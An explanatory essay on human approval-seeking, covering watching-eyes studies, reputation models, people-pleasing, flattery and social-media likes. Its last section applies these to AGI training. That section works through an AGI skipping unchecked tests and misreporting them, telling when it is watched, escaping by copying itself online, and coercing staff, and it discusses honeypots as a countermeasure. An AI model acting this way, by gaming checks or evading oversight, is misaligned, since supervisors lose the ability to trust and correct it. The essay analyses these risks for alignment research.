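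Later studies have mostly failed to show that pictures of eyes make people more generous. Nettle (2013) combined seven dictator-game studies with 887 participants and found that the pictures made people more likely to give something but did not increase the average gift. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, then found no reliable effect on either. Their two analyses covered 26 experiments with 2,700 people and 27 experiments with nearly 20,000, according to Fradera (2016) in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, ran two online studies of how people divide money when the other person can refuse the offer. In the second, people who saw an eye offered an equal split 75% of the time, compared with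 89% for those who saw a cloud.

Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replies that the effect may be fragile in economic games but real in settings like the coffee room, which the analysis by Northover and colleagues left out. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* offers some support for this. It combined 15 experiments with 2,035 people and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. Images of eyes may be better at preventing a clear wrong, such as taking coffee without paying, than at encouraging a gift nobody is obliged to make. But Nettle accepts that confirming this would take new studies in the right settings.

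Real observers have a more reliable effect, though usually a small one. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 134 results in *Does observability affect prosociality?* and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observable and behaving well towards others, so observation accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.35 when somebody was there only to watch, as in one study where the observers stood directly behind the participants. Outside the laboratory, it was 0.08.

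These small effects may understate how much good conduct depends on an audience, because an experiment that compares watched people with unwatched ones will underestimate the difference if the unwatched people feel watched too. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues asked 355 students to divide $10. The students gave no more when other participants would see their decisions. Those in the public condition did feel more observed, but those who decided anonymously also felt somewhat observed. The pictures of eyes didn't make anyone feel more observed, so this study cannot show what happens when people merely imagine an audience.

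### What onlookers infer, and why payment can backfire

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2006) put these motives into a single model. In a simple form, it is:

value of a good act = satisfaction from the act itself + value of any payment + value of what others infer − cost of the act

The third term depends on who else does the same thing and why, so adding a payment can reduce the number of people who act well.

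Suppose 100 people in a town could give blood, and the time and discomfort would be a loss of 11 units to each donor. A donor gains 10 units from onlookers' good opinion if they are sure she is kind, and proportionately less if they have doubts. The third group cares about money but not about anyone's opinion.

| | 20 devoted people | 50 ordinary people | 30 people who want money |
|---|---|---|---|
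| Satisfaction from giving | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of a payment | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Good opinion, if every donor is kind | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Without payment, an ordinary person gains 2 + 10 − 11 = 1, so she gives. The devoted people give too, and the town has 70 donors, all of them kind. When the blood bank starts to pay, the third group joins in, because 12 − 11 = 1. Now only 70 of the 100 donors are kind, so a donor's reputation is worth 7 instead of 10. An ordinary person now gets 2 + 1 + 7 − 11 = −1, so she stops giving. Once all the ordinary people have stopped, payment has reduced the number of donors from 70 to 50, and only 20 of those 50 are kind, so giving looks even less impressive.

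If everybody gave in secret, the good-opinion row would disappear. Only the 20 devoted people would then give without payment, and paying would raise the number to 50. Under the model, payment should therefore do more harm, or less good, when others can see the act. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in 2009 by asking people to press keys to earn money for charity. Paying them personally as well made them work harder in private but made little difference in public, which fits the model. But blood banks have mostly attracted more donors by offering rewards, so payment may rarely reduce the total.

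The model also gives the girl's father another reason not to pay her for honest answers. If he did, a truthful answer would no longer show him, or her friends, that she was honest. The model is less likely to explain why the toddlers in the previous section helped less after receiving cubes, because they were probably too young to think about what their helping revealed about them.

Bénabou and Tirole point out that a person can be her own onlooker. People forget why they acted, and later judge their character by what they did. An employee who returns a wallet can go on thinking of herself as honest, which is one way to explain theft aversion. On this reading, the desire for a good opinion never quite disappears, even when nobody else can find out.

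### People who can ignore disapproval

Dana and colleagues recall Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king and take the throne. People with power, by contrast, can often be seen but do not have to care. Dana and colleagues suspect that invisibility frees people to do wrong more than this kind of invincibility does, since someone who is safe from punishment may still mind what others think of him.

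Diplomats' parking records in New York come close to testing this. Until 2002, immunity protected officials at the United Nations from having to pay parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel reported in 2007 that diplomats from countries with little corruption, such as Norway, left hardly any tickets unpaid, while those from very corrupt countries left many. When the city gained the right to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98%. Some officials had therefore followed the rule without any threat, but most of the violations came from people who stopped once they could lose their plates. Colleagues at home may also have disapproved of unpaid tickets more in some countries than in others, so the Norwegians' good conduct does not prove that they believed in the rule themselves.

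Diplomats do not take up their posts at random, and people who seek power may differ from those who don't. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by assigning people to lead groups in a game played for money. Leaders who had more followers, or more freedom over how to divide the money, more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Those who had scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but power affected them too. However, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful made people more selfish only if being moral was not important to their self-image. Wealth, which also gives people some independence from others' opinions, does not seem to make them less considerate in general. When James Andreoni and colleagues had letters misdelivered in a Dutch city, rich households passed them on more often than poor ones.

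Byrnes suggests that powerful people still want approval. They surround themselves with flunkies because flattery feels good, and even independent-minded people become more flattering around someone important. Powerful people can therefore get approval without deserving it, and an AGI far more powerful than its supervisors might be able to do the same. Byrnes also thinks disapproval hurts less if we see the critic as unimportant or as an enemy, or if we avoid thinking about him, all of which power makes easier.

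### Conscience or a lingering fear of discovery

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward would discourage someone from breaking a norm even if nobody would ever find out, at least in the short term, though perhaps only slightly. A secret lie feels bad because it resembles earlier lies that were discovered. The feeling would not go away at once even if the liar knew she was safe. Similarly, someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even though she knows the spider cannot get out.

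A different explanation is that people are never completely sure that nobody will find out. Rotella and colleagues attribute kindness in anonymous settings to the benefits of a good reputation and uncertainty about whether an act will affect it. If a lie gains $1 and discovery would cost $50 in lost trust, even a 3% chance of discovery makes the expected loss $1.50, which is more than the gain.

Morris and Cushman (2018) use the language of reinforcement learning to compare theories of why people comply with norms, and this language helps distinguish the cautious person from the one Byrnes describes. The cautious person works out the likely consequences of lying, so she would lie as soon as she became convinced that nobody could find out. The person Byrnes describes has a learned reaction that does not depend on her current beliefs, so she would take longer to change.

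The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that people weigh the gain from a lie against a small risk of being caught. If they did, they should lie more when the gain is larger, unless they expect the penalty to grow too, but paying people 500 times as much made little difference to what they reported in private. Cameras and bystanders also hardly affected what people did with the wallets.

Byrnes's view could still explain why people stay honest over 50 private reports, because a dread of lying fades only when someone lies and nothing bad follows. Under the learning rule from the first section, a dread worth 10 units would shrink to about 1 after ten unpunished lies. But someone who never lies never learns that lying is safe, so her dread doesn't fade. A childhood fear of discovery could therefore last for life in an honest adult, who might experience it as conscience.

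None of these experiments could distinguish someone who is honest to please an imagined onlooker from someone who wants to tell the truth for its own sake. They remove only the real onlooker, so the fixed cost of lying that Abeler and colleagues measured could come from a norm the person holds, from guilt or from the thought of an admired teacher. Researchers would learn more by changing what the imagined onlooker approves of, as when the girl's father starts to laugh at her scruples, and observing whether private honesty changes too.

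The die-roll method also describes only groups, but the girl's father wants to know about one child, and he cannot put her through the same evening 600 times. Supervisors could run many copies of an AI system through the same situation, although the results would mean little if the system suspected a test.

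## When do people pursue approval instead of what it was meant to reward?

The girl's father praises her because he wants her to practise and to be honest about it. But she could learn to win approval in other ways. She could agree with whatever he says about music, make sure he walks in during the piece she plays best, or give up the piano for something her friends admire more. Psychologists study adult versions of these habits as people-pleasing, impression management and status-seeking.

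### Pleasing people to feel worthwhile

People-pleasers put other people's wishes before their own, often because they fear rejection. The psychologist Jennifer Crocker approached such fears by asking what people base their self-worth on. Her questionnaire, described in *Contingencies of Self-Worth on Positive and Negative Events*, covers seven areas: other people's approval, appearance, competition, academic work, family support, virtue and God's love. Someone who bases her self-worth on approval will disagree with the statement "I don't care what other people think of me". She may also value virtue, but a friend's disapproval will hurt her even when she knows she has behaved well.

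*The Pursuit of Self-Esteem and Its Motivational Implications* points out that people find it hard to shrug off a failure in an area their self-worth depends on. They therefore try hard to avoid one. If the girl's father winces at a wrong note, she could take it as a sign that she needs to practise that bar. But if her self-worth depends on his approval, she takes it as a sign that she is a disappointment, and she may stop playing difficult pieces while he is at home. His reactions would then no longer help her improve at those pieces.

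In a 2002 study, Crocker and two colleagues followed 32 students who were waiting to hear from graduate schools. The students' self-esteem rose when a school accepted them and fell when one rejected them, and the changes were larger in those who staked their self-worth on academic success. *Simplified and shortened French adaptation of a self-esteem contingency measure* reports that Sargent and colleagues found that relying on external sources of self-worth, such as appearance, predicted a rise in depressive symptoms over the academic year, whereas relying on internal ones, such as virtue, did not. These studies followed people over time, so they are more informative than a single survey, but an anxious temperament could still explain both the reliance on approval and the depression.

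In 1983 the psychiatrist Aaron Beck described a clinical version of the trait, which he called sociotropy: an excessive need for other people's acceptance and closeness. He thought it made people prone to depression after a rejection or the end of a relationship. In 2012 Julie Exline and colleagues tested whether sociotropic students would go along with someone over something trivial. An actor posing as another participant took a few sweets from a bowl, then offered the bowl to the student. Students who were more sociotropic took more sweets and matched the actor more closely.

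Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Mental Health Implications of People‐Pleasing*, measured people-pleasing in 2,203 first-year students at a Chinese university. Students with higher scores tended to be more neurotic (a correlation of 0.42), lonelier (0.41) and lower in wellbeing (−0.25). Kuang and colleagues had expected people-pleasers to be agreeable, meaning friendly and considerate, but the correlation with agreeableness was slightly negative (−0.08). People-pleasing, at least as this questionnaire measures it, therefore seems to have more to do with anxiety than with kindness. But the students rated themselves on every measure, and anxious people may describe both their habits and their lives more gloomily.

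Clinical writers also say that people-pleasers hide their own needs and exhaust themselves, but Kuang and colleagues did not measure exhaustion. The best evidence on whether hiding feelings exhausts people comes from workers who have to be pleasant, such as waiters and call-centre staff. In 2011, Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe combined 95 studies of such work and found a correlation of about 0.4 between faking feelings and emotional exhaustion. Workers who tried to feel the emotions they showed were hardly more exhausted than others. If the same is true of people-pleasers, agreeing with others may tire them less than pretending to agree.

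### Choosing what to show

Impression management is the attempt to control what other people think of us. In 1990, Mark Leary and Robin Kowalski separated how much someone wants to make an impression from which impression she tries to make. They thought the desire to make an impression depended on how useful it would be, how much she values what it could bring her, and how far her present image falls short of the one she wants. Her choice of impression depends on how she sees herself, what sort of person she would like or hate to be, what her role requires, and what her audience values and already believes about her.

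In a 1975 experiment by Mark Zanna and Susan Pack, a man's desirability affected whether women tried to make an impression on him, and his views affected which impression they tried to make. Female students at Princeton expected to meet a man, and read that he held either traditional or modern views about women. When he sounded desirable, the students described themselves in ways that fitted his views. Those who expected a desirable man with traditional views also did worse on a supposed intelligence test that they thought he would see. When he sounded undesirable, his views made little difference.

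Impression management need not be dishonest. If the girl starts her best piece when she hears her father's key in the door, he learns something true about her playing but overestimates the rest of it. The habit can still be harmful. Leary and two colleagues argued in 1994 that it leads people to risk their health, for example by sunbathing to look attractive or by not buying condoms out of embarrassment.

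Byrnes thinks the wish for credit and the fear of blame both come from Approval Reward and explain much of why people help each other. A nurse who wants her colleagues' thanks has a reason to take on a difficult shift. But the same motives lead people to fight over credit, pretend they never noticed a problem, and sugar-coat bad news. How the nurse acts depends partly on what her colleagues can see. If nobody knows she noticed a faulty monitor, keeping quiet protects her from blame better than reporting it late would.

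### Flattering the powerful

People who depend on a powerful person have an obvious reason to flatter him, which gives him a reason to doubt their sincerity. The psychologist Edward Jones called this the ingratiator's dilemma in the 1960s. But people are often not suspicious enough. Randall Gordon combined earlier studies in 1996 and found that ingratiation made people like the flatterer more, although it had less effect on how they rated the flatterer's work. Roos Vonk later found that people who are flattered like the flatterer more than onlookers do, perhaps because they enjoy the praise and don't want to question it.

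The economist Canice Prendergast showed in 1993 how an organisation can produce yes-men even if nobody enjoys flattery. A manager often cannot find out whether an adviser's report was correct, so she judges it by comparing it with what she has found out herself. Suppose they both investigate whether a new product will sell. The adviser is right 80% of the time, the manager is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If he reports honestly:

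chance that they agree = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

chance that they are right when they agree = 0.56 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 90%

An adviser who simply guessed would agree with her only half the time, so rewarding agreement encourages him to investigate. But if he learns what she thinks, he can agree with her every time. Her decisions will then be right 70% of the time, instead of the 80% she would get by following his honest advice. If she doesn't realise he is copying her, she will also be 90% confident that they are right. Prendergast concluded that firms may have to weaken the rewards for effort to get honest advice.

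Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern found signs of such overconfidence in a 2011 study of American companies. They asked chief executives and people who worked with them how often others flattered or agreed with the executives. Executives who received more flattery and agreement rated their own judgement more highly. When their companies did badly, they were less likely to change strategy and more likely to lose their jobs. Flattery may not have caused all of this, because stubborn executives may attract flatterers when honest colleagues give up on them. But we would expect the same pattern if executives mistook agreement for independent evidence.

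Gareth Keeves, Westphal and Michael McDonald found in 2017 that managers who ingratiated themselves with their chief executive tended to resent him for it, and that resentful managers were more likely to criticise him to journalists. He may therefore take their flattery as a sign of support while they are coming to resent him.

### Prestige, dominance and giant yams

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that people can gain high status through dominance or prestige. Others defer to a dominant person out of fear, but they defer freely to a prestigious person because they want to learn from her. A good hunter's neighbours might bring her gifts and listen to her opinions, and in return they get to stay close and watch how she hunts. On this account, people want prestige because natural selection favoured those who had it, and they admire skilful people because doing so gave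 admirers a chance to learn.

In 2013, Joey Cheng and colleagues compared dominance and prestige as routes to influence. They put 191 students into small groups to decide which supplies would be most useful to a crew stranded on the Moon. Students rated by their groups as dominant or prestigious had more influence over the decision, but only the prestigious ones were well liked. Byrnes makes a similar distinction. He attributes prestige-seeking to Approval Reward and thinks a separate drive makes people want others to fear them.

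Prestige is a poor guide to skill when nobody can judge the skill directly. In 2009 Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff had groups of students solve maths problems together. The groups wrongly thought their more dominant members were better at maths. These members mostly spoke up sooner and more often, and in 94% of cases the group's final answer was the first one anybody had suggested. So a student who wanted her group to admire her ability would have done better to speak early and often than to think carefully about the problems.

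Admirers also face the problem of credit assignment. They can see that the hunter is successful but not which of her habits make her so, and Henrich and Gil-White therefore expect them to copy many of her habits. They may come to admire her hat as well as her aim, and other people can then gain some prestige by wearing a hat like hers.

This helps explain why people compete over things that have little value in themselves. The anthropologist William Bascom described in 1948 how men on the Pacific island of Pohnpei competed to bring the largest yam to a feast. They grew these yams in secret, and some were so big that it took several men to carry one. Suppose that each man would slightly prefer to grow small, tasty yams, but also wants his neighbours' admiration:

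value of growing a kind of yam = own pleasure in it + 10 × share of neighbours who admire it

A man might get 3 units of pleasure from small yams and 2 from giant ones, plus 1 unit for every 10% of his neighbours who admire the kind he grows. If 60% admire giant yams and 40% admire small ones, giant yams are worth 2 + 6 = 8 to him and small ones are worth 3 + 4 = 7, so he grows giant ones. If this makes him look like another admirer of giant yams, his neighbours have even more reason to grow them. With the shares reversed, everyone would have ended up growing small yams. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward makes many enthusiasms and principles spread like this, so nobody can predict from the drive alone what a community will care about.

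### Likes as rewards

Social media companies have made approval easy to count, and researchers have used their records to test whether people respond to approval as animals respond to food. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They adapted a model of how quickly a rat presses a lever. In a simple form, it says:

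net value of a post = likes − effort ÷ wait − average reward rate × wait

Posting again soon after the last post takes more effort, but waiting longer means missing likes, and more of them when likes are plentiful. The best wait between posts is the square root of the ratio of effort to the average reward rate. If effort is 4 and the average rate is 1, someone should post every two days, and if the rate rises to 4, she should post every day.

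On Instagram, people waited about 18% less (roughly eight hours) between posts when their recent rate of likes was high. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model fitted the timing of posts better than one in which likes made no difference. These records cannot rule out other causes, such as a holiday that gives someone both more to post and more attractive pictures. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

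Likes may also affect what people say. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a program to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. People whose outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect was small, and smaller still in people who had used Twitter for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. The analysis controlled for how much people tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets got.

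In two experiments with 240 people, Brady and colleagues asked participants to choose between an outraged and a neutral tweet 30 times. When outrage earned more likes, participants increasingly chose it. But the researchers had given them an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can quickly learn what an audience rewards, but are weaker evidence of how much people want those rewards. Participants were also more likely to choose an outraged tweet on their first turn, before they had received any likes, if most of the tweets in their feed had been outraged.

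Someone who learns to post angrily may have become angrier, or may only have learned to sound angry. Brady and colleagues measured only words, so they could not tell which had happened. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they were just after they had tweeted. Readers of the tweets consistently thought the tweeters were more outraged than they had said. If readers take angry words at face value, they will also overestimate how angry their own side is, and may sound angrier themselves to fit in.

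The people who post most on social media don't necessarily want approval most. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) found that a mixture of reward learning and habit explained the posting of 2,696 Twitter users better than either did alone, and better than Lindström and colleagues' model. In their model, habit means posting at the same rate as before regardless of likes. More frequent posters relied more on habit. Some may have started posting for the likes and continued after the likes stopped mattering much.

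Adolescents may care more about likes than adults do. In *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted a learning model to the posts of 16,613 Instagram users. They estimated that adolescents adjusted their posting to likes at a rate 44% higher than adults did, but individuals varied so much that the average gap was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In an experiment with 194 people, a sudden drop in likes also lowered adolescents' moods more than adults'. Turner and colleagues, however, found no link between wellbeing and how strongly people learned from likes.

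Approval seems to lose value for people who have plenty of it. Lindström and colleagues estimated that each like was worth less to people with more followers. A reader asked Byrnes why people don't just form groups and admire one another. Byrnes replied that friends do this to some extent, but that approval stops feeling important when it comes from someone who will admire us whatever we do, so we look for someone harder to impress. He also thinks deferring to someone is a credible sign of admiration or fear because it means giving up something you want, and that two people can't defer to each other at once. For example, if one wants to talk about trains and the other about dinosaurs, one of them has to give way.

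### The pill and the secret solution

Another reader told Byrnes that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel as if she had solved a famous problem, and asked why she would turn down that reward if her brain learns by reinforcement.

Byrnes thinks she probably works on the problem because she is curious, wants people to admire her, or both. The pill would give her neither an answer nor admirers. She may know that it would feel wonderful, but knowing this is not enough to make her want it, just as people can know that cocaine feels wonderful without wanting it. For the same reason, he expects her to refuse a false memory of solving the problem. Her refusal shows that she wants something other than a pleasant feeling, but not that she is curious, since someone who cared only about fame would also refuse.

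Suppose instead that someone secretly tells her the solution and lets her take all the credit. Byrnes thinks at least some people would accept, and that the interesting question is why anyone would refuse. He answers that Approval Reward depends on what a person is thinking when she imagines the applause. If she also thinks about how she got the solution, the applause may no longer feel good. In the earlier sections' terms, she wants to deserve admiration as well as have it.

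She might also refuse because she fears that colleagues would expose her by asking how she thought of the crucial step, or because she wants the pleasure of solving the problem herself. A third offer would help to separate these motives. It would let her solve the problem herself, on condition that nobody ever learned who had done it.

| Offer | She wants admiration | She wants to deserve admiration | She wants to solve the problem |
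|---|---|---|---|
| A pill that gives only the good feeling | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The solution in secret, with all the credit | Accepts, if she feels safe | Refuses | Refuses |
| A solution of her own, published anonymously | Refuses | Torn | Accepts |

Some real cases come close to these offers. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel took credit for discoveries that nobody had made. He invented data for more than fifty papers and had a distinguished career until three younger colleagues reported their suspicions in 2011. By contrast, Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down a Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010. But he did not publish anonymously, and he objected to the second prize partly because he thought another mathematician, Richard Hamilton, deserved as much credit. This suggests he cared about fair credit even though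 he did not want the honours.

Giving up pleasure or enduring pain does not prove that a person is indifferent to approval. A reader asked Byrnes about a captured revolutionary who lets his torturers kill him rather than reveal a secret. Byrnes replied that the thought of his comrades' admiration is a real reward and could outweigh the pain. On this account, someone could die for a cause and still be seeking approval from people with very demanding standards.

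### What the approvers can see

Stapel often gave his collaborators finished data that he claimed to have collected himself, so they could approve of his results without seeing how he got them. People can also reward the wrong thing when there is no fraud. Scott Carrell and James West examined the records of more than 10,000 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random. They reported in 2010 that teachers with better ratings tended to have students who did well in the introductory maths course but worse in later ones. The students rated their teachers before they could know how well the lessons had prepared them for those later courses. The records do not show why the teachers taught as they did, but a teacher who mainly wanted good ratings would have had a reason to focus on the introductory exam.

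People can also choose their approvers. Byrnes expects someone whose friends disapprove of her interests to spend less time with them and find friends who think her interests are cool. This is harmless when a lonely chess player joins a club, but it can do harm when an engineer takes her designs to whichever colleague finds the fewest faults. People also choose whom to follow on social media. Brady and colleagues found that people in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, but could not tell how much of this was because the networks had changed them and how much was because angry people had sought out angry company.

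Status-seeking works better when the people who give the approval have to rely on the work. The philosopher David Hull argued in 1988 that this is why science can depend on researchers who want credit. Scientists gain credit mainly when others use their results. A scientist who builds on a false result wastes her time, so she has a selfish reason to complain about it. Stapel's career shows that exposing false results can take years, particularly in fields where researchers seldom repeat one another's experiments.

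Wanting credit can even lead scientists to divide up their work more sensibly, as Philip Kitcher argued in 1990. Suppose ten researchers could try to solve a problem by one method that has an 80% chance of working or by another that has a 30% chance, however many people use it. If each picks the more promising method, all ten will use the first and have an 80% chance of solving the problem. But if those who use a successful method share the credit equally, each of the ten can expect 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.08 of it, while one who switched to the other method could expect 0.3. With seven people on the first method and three on the second, nobody gains by switching. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance of solving the problem then rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

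Experiments on Wikipedia show that praise can increase useful work. In 2012 Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt gave "barnstars", tokens of thanks that any editor can award, to a random selection of the site's most active editors. Over the next three months, the recipients did about 60% more editing than similar editors who had not received one. Jana Gallus later gave an award to editors chosen at random from about 4,000 newcomers to the German-language site, and they were about 20% more likely than the rest to keep editing the following month. The awards brought the editors no money or career benefit, and most readers would never know their names. Other editors could look up every change they had made and undo the bad ones, so pretending to be useful would have been hard.

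## Why might reward from a supervisor teach an AGI only to avoid being caught?

An AGI's supervisors would probably find its work harder to check than Wikipedia editors find one another's, because it could work faster than they could review and might understand the work better than they did. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025), Byrnes argues that this difficulty would shape what the AGI wants. If supervisors punish only the lies they detect, the same punishments could teach either "lying is bad" or "getting caught lying is bad", and he expects the AGI to learn the second.

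### From a skipped test to a scheme

Byrnes's argument can be applied to an AGI that tests a company's software and could sometimes skip a tedious test and claim to have run it.

1. The supervisors base the reward on what they can see, such as reports and logs, so it is behaviourist. Byrnes thinks this is true of almost every reward in the research literature, including scores in video games and the ratings that a program gives a chatbot's answers after learning from people's judgements.
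2. The AGI can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and the supervisors will not notice every breach, especially in unclear cases.
3. When they miss a skipped test, the AGI gets the reward for a finished job. Its rewards therefore fit "run every test" only roughly, and fit "run every test that somebody might check" much better.
4. Credit assignment gradually moves value from the first rule to the second.
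5. The AGI applies the lesson to much bigger opportunities. In Byrnes's main example, it would love to put a secret copy of itself on the internet, where the copy could gather money and power by any means and use them for whatever the original wants.

Byrnes calls this scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for opportunities to escape control or do something terrible. An AGI that never found an opportunity would still be scheming.

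The first four steps are close to what happened to the girl when her father praised her for the neighbour's playing. The fifth step needs more defence. Byrnes argues that a copy of the AGI on the outside would help it with almost any goal. If the AGI wanted to write a great scientific paper, the copy could run experiments or hire ghostwriters, and if it wanted reward, the copy could blackmail the laboratory's staff. He admits that the argument is not conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the most effective strategy.

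Byrnes also compares the AGI to a small boy who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then says he wants to go to outer space. It is easy to stop the boy from going to space but very hard to stop him from wanting to, because someone would have to keep him off every hill and tree. Yet nearly everyone has got away with a few small lies, and few people then want to rob banks. Byrnes would attribute this to social drives that an AGI would lack by default. His fifth step therefore depends heavily on whether human rewards work differently from an AGI's.

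### What selective cheating earns

Suppose that skipping a test saves an AGI time worth 1 unit of reward, and that it loses 5 units if a supervisor finds out. If the risk of detection is 90% for half the tests and 2% for the other half, the AGI would learn to skip only the tests in the second half.

skipping a risky test = 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5

skipping a safe test = 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.9

| What the AGI does | Risky half | Safe half | Average per test |
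|---|---|---|---|
| Never skips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always skips | −3.5 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
| Skips only when it is safe | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

An AGI that can't tell which tests its supervisors check would do best never to skip any. Once it can tell, it earns more reward by skipping only the tests they don't check. A more perceptive AGI therefore has more reason to cheat, even with the same supervisors and the same penalty.

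The supervisors could remove this incentive without catching everything. Skipping lowers the AGI's expected reward when the risk of detection is above 20%, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. They could instead leave the risk at 2% and raise the penalty above 50. But supervisors sometimes punish innocent mistakes too, and penalties that large might make the AGI reluctant to do anything unusual.

### The robot and the hidden button

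Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. He thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following them, but would be ruthless and deceptive underneath. He doesn't expect it to become proud of following the rules, though a child might.

Suppose the robot follows a rule 100 times in front of its supervisor and 100 times when he is away, and he gives it 10 units of reward each time he sees it do so. If the robot's value function assigns 10 units to following the rule, its prediction will be 10 units too high every time he is away. If it assigns 10 units only to following the rule in front of him, all its predictions will be right. The robot can make this distinction because it can see whether he is in the room, even though it never sees him press the button.

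This explanation assumes that the robot can tell when its supervisor is watching. If the supervisor watched at random times through a hidden camera, the robot couldn't tell when it was being watched, so it might still credit the reward to following the rules. Byrnes expects very powerful AI to be good at distinguishing tests from real situations, so he would not rely on the camera for long.

It also matters whether the learner sees its supervisor react. An AGI that sees a frown just before each punishment will want to prevent frowns, much as the AGI in the first section wanted the button press. *Reward button alignment* suggests that a powerful AGI that wants button presses might build more buttons connected to itself, or force people to press the one it has.

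If the AGI never sees its supervisors react, it may not think about them at all. Byrnes grants that it might just dislike the kinds of cheating that leave obvious traces. He considers this the best case but still very bad, because the AGI would not mind cheating that left no trace. He also expects it to notice eventually what the cheating it dislikes has in common, much as someone who has enjoyed twenty dishes containing cashews will realise that she likes cashews.

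### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes thinks people are different because some of their rewards depend on what they are thinking. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines an all-powerful being called Omega offering him a series of deals that nobody will ever know about. On the first day, he agrees to put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for anyone on Earth to observe, in exchange for preventing 100,000 people from contracting HIV. By the tenth day, the deal is a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for vaporising a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, and he refuses.

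Nobody could punish Byrnes for accepting the last deal, but he would know that the aliens had died, and he thinks this thought would trigger a real penalty in his brain. That penalty would come from Sympathy Reward, and Approval Reward would work similarly if he imagined what a friend would think of him. An AGI with a behaviourist reward would get no penalty unless somebody caught it.

His theory is that such feelings last because the thought itself keeps triggering a real penalty. In his example, someone whose brain punished only the sight of a spider would feel better as soon as she closed her eyes, and would soon learn to ignore hidden spiders.

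Byrnes adds that the brain's detector for thoughts of other people responds to such thoughts at any time but learns only when another person is present. Most people therefore don't gradually learn that they can harm absent friends without feeling bad.

The worked example can include this feeling as an inner cost, *h*, which the AGI pays whenever it skips a test. Skipping a safe test is then worth 0.9 − *h*, so it stops paying once *h* is above 0.9. Suppose early training gives the AGI an inner cost of 2, which loses a tenth of its value each time the AGI imagines skipping a test and no disapproval follows:

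after seven times: 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96

after eight times: 2 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.86

After the eighth time, the AGI gains more than it loses by skipping safe tests. If it had something like Approval Reward, imagining the skipped test could trigger disapproval again and keep the penalty at 2.

These numbers are also only illustrative, and the result holds only if imagining a breach is enough to weaken the feeling. If only an actual unpunished breach weakens it, as with the dread of lying discussed earlier, an AGI with an inner penalty of 2 would never deliberately skip a test, so the penalty would not fall. A fixed inner penalty also can't fully explain human honesty, since much larger payments made little difference in the die-roll experiments.

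### Simple rules and false opportunities

An AGI might learn "never skip a test" rather than "never skip a test that somebody might check", because the first rule is simpler and learning systems often favour simple rules. Byrnes replies that a tendency towards simplicity decides which rule a system learns only when the evidence fits both. Existing programs can learn rules with exceptions. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

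The worked example suggests that the objection is right about the start of training. A learner that treats all the tests alike expects to lose 1.3 units by skipping one. But suppose it learns to recognise the safe tests and occasionally skips one by accident, gaining 0.9 units on average. With the learning rate of 0.2 from the first section, its estimate for skipping a safe test would rise from −1.3 to −0.86, −0.51, −0.23 and about 0 over the first four skips, and become positive after the fifth. The simple rule would last only if the AGI made very few of these accidental skips, or if its supervisors caught most of them.

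Supervisors could also plant false opportunities to cheat, called honeypots. For example, they might make a test look unmonitored and then punish the AGI for skipping it. In the worked example, skipping would no longer be worthwhile if slightly under a fifth of the tests that seemed safe to skip were honeypots, provided the AGI could not recognise them. Byrnes thinks programmers should use honeypots as a check, but he does not think punishing an AGI for falling for them would remove its wish to cheat.

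He compares the AGI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught escaping several times and punished harshly. During a riot, the prisoner finds the guards dead and the door open, and a bus is about to leave for a country that will not send him back. Nobody would expect him to wait in his cell for the police. The example shows that punishment may fail to remove a desire, but the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, whereas supervisors might start using honeypots before an AGI had formed any wish to escape.

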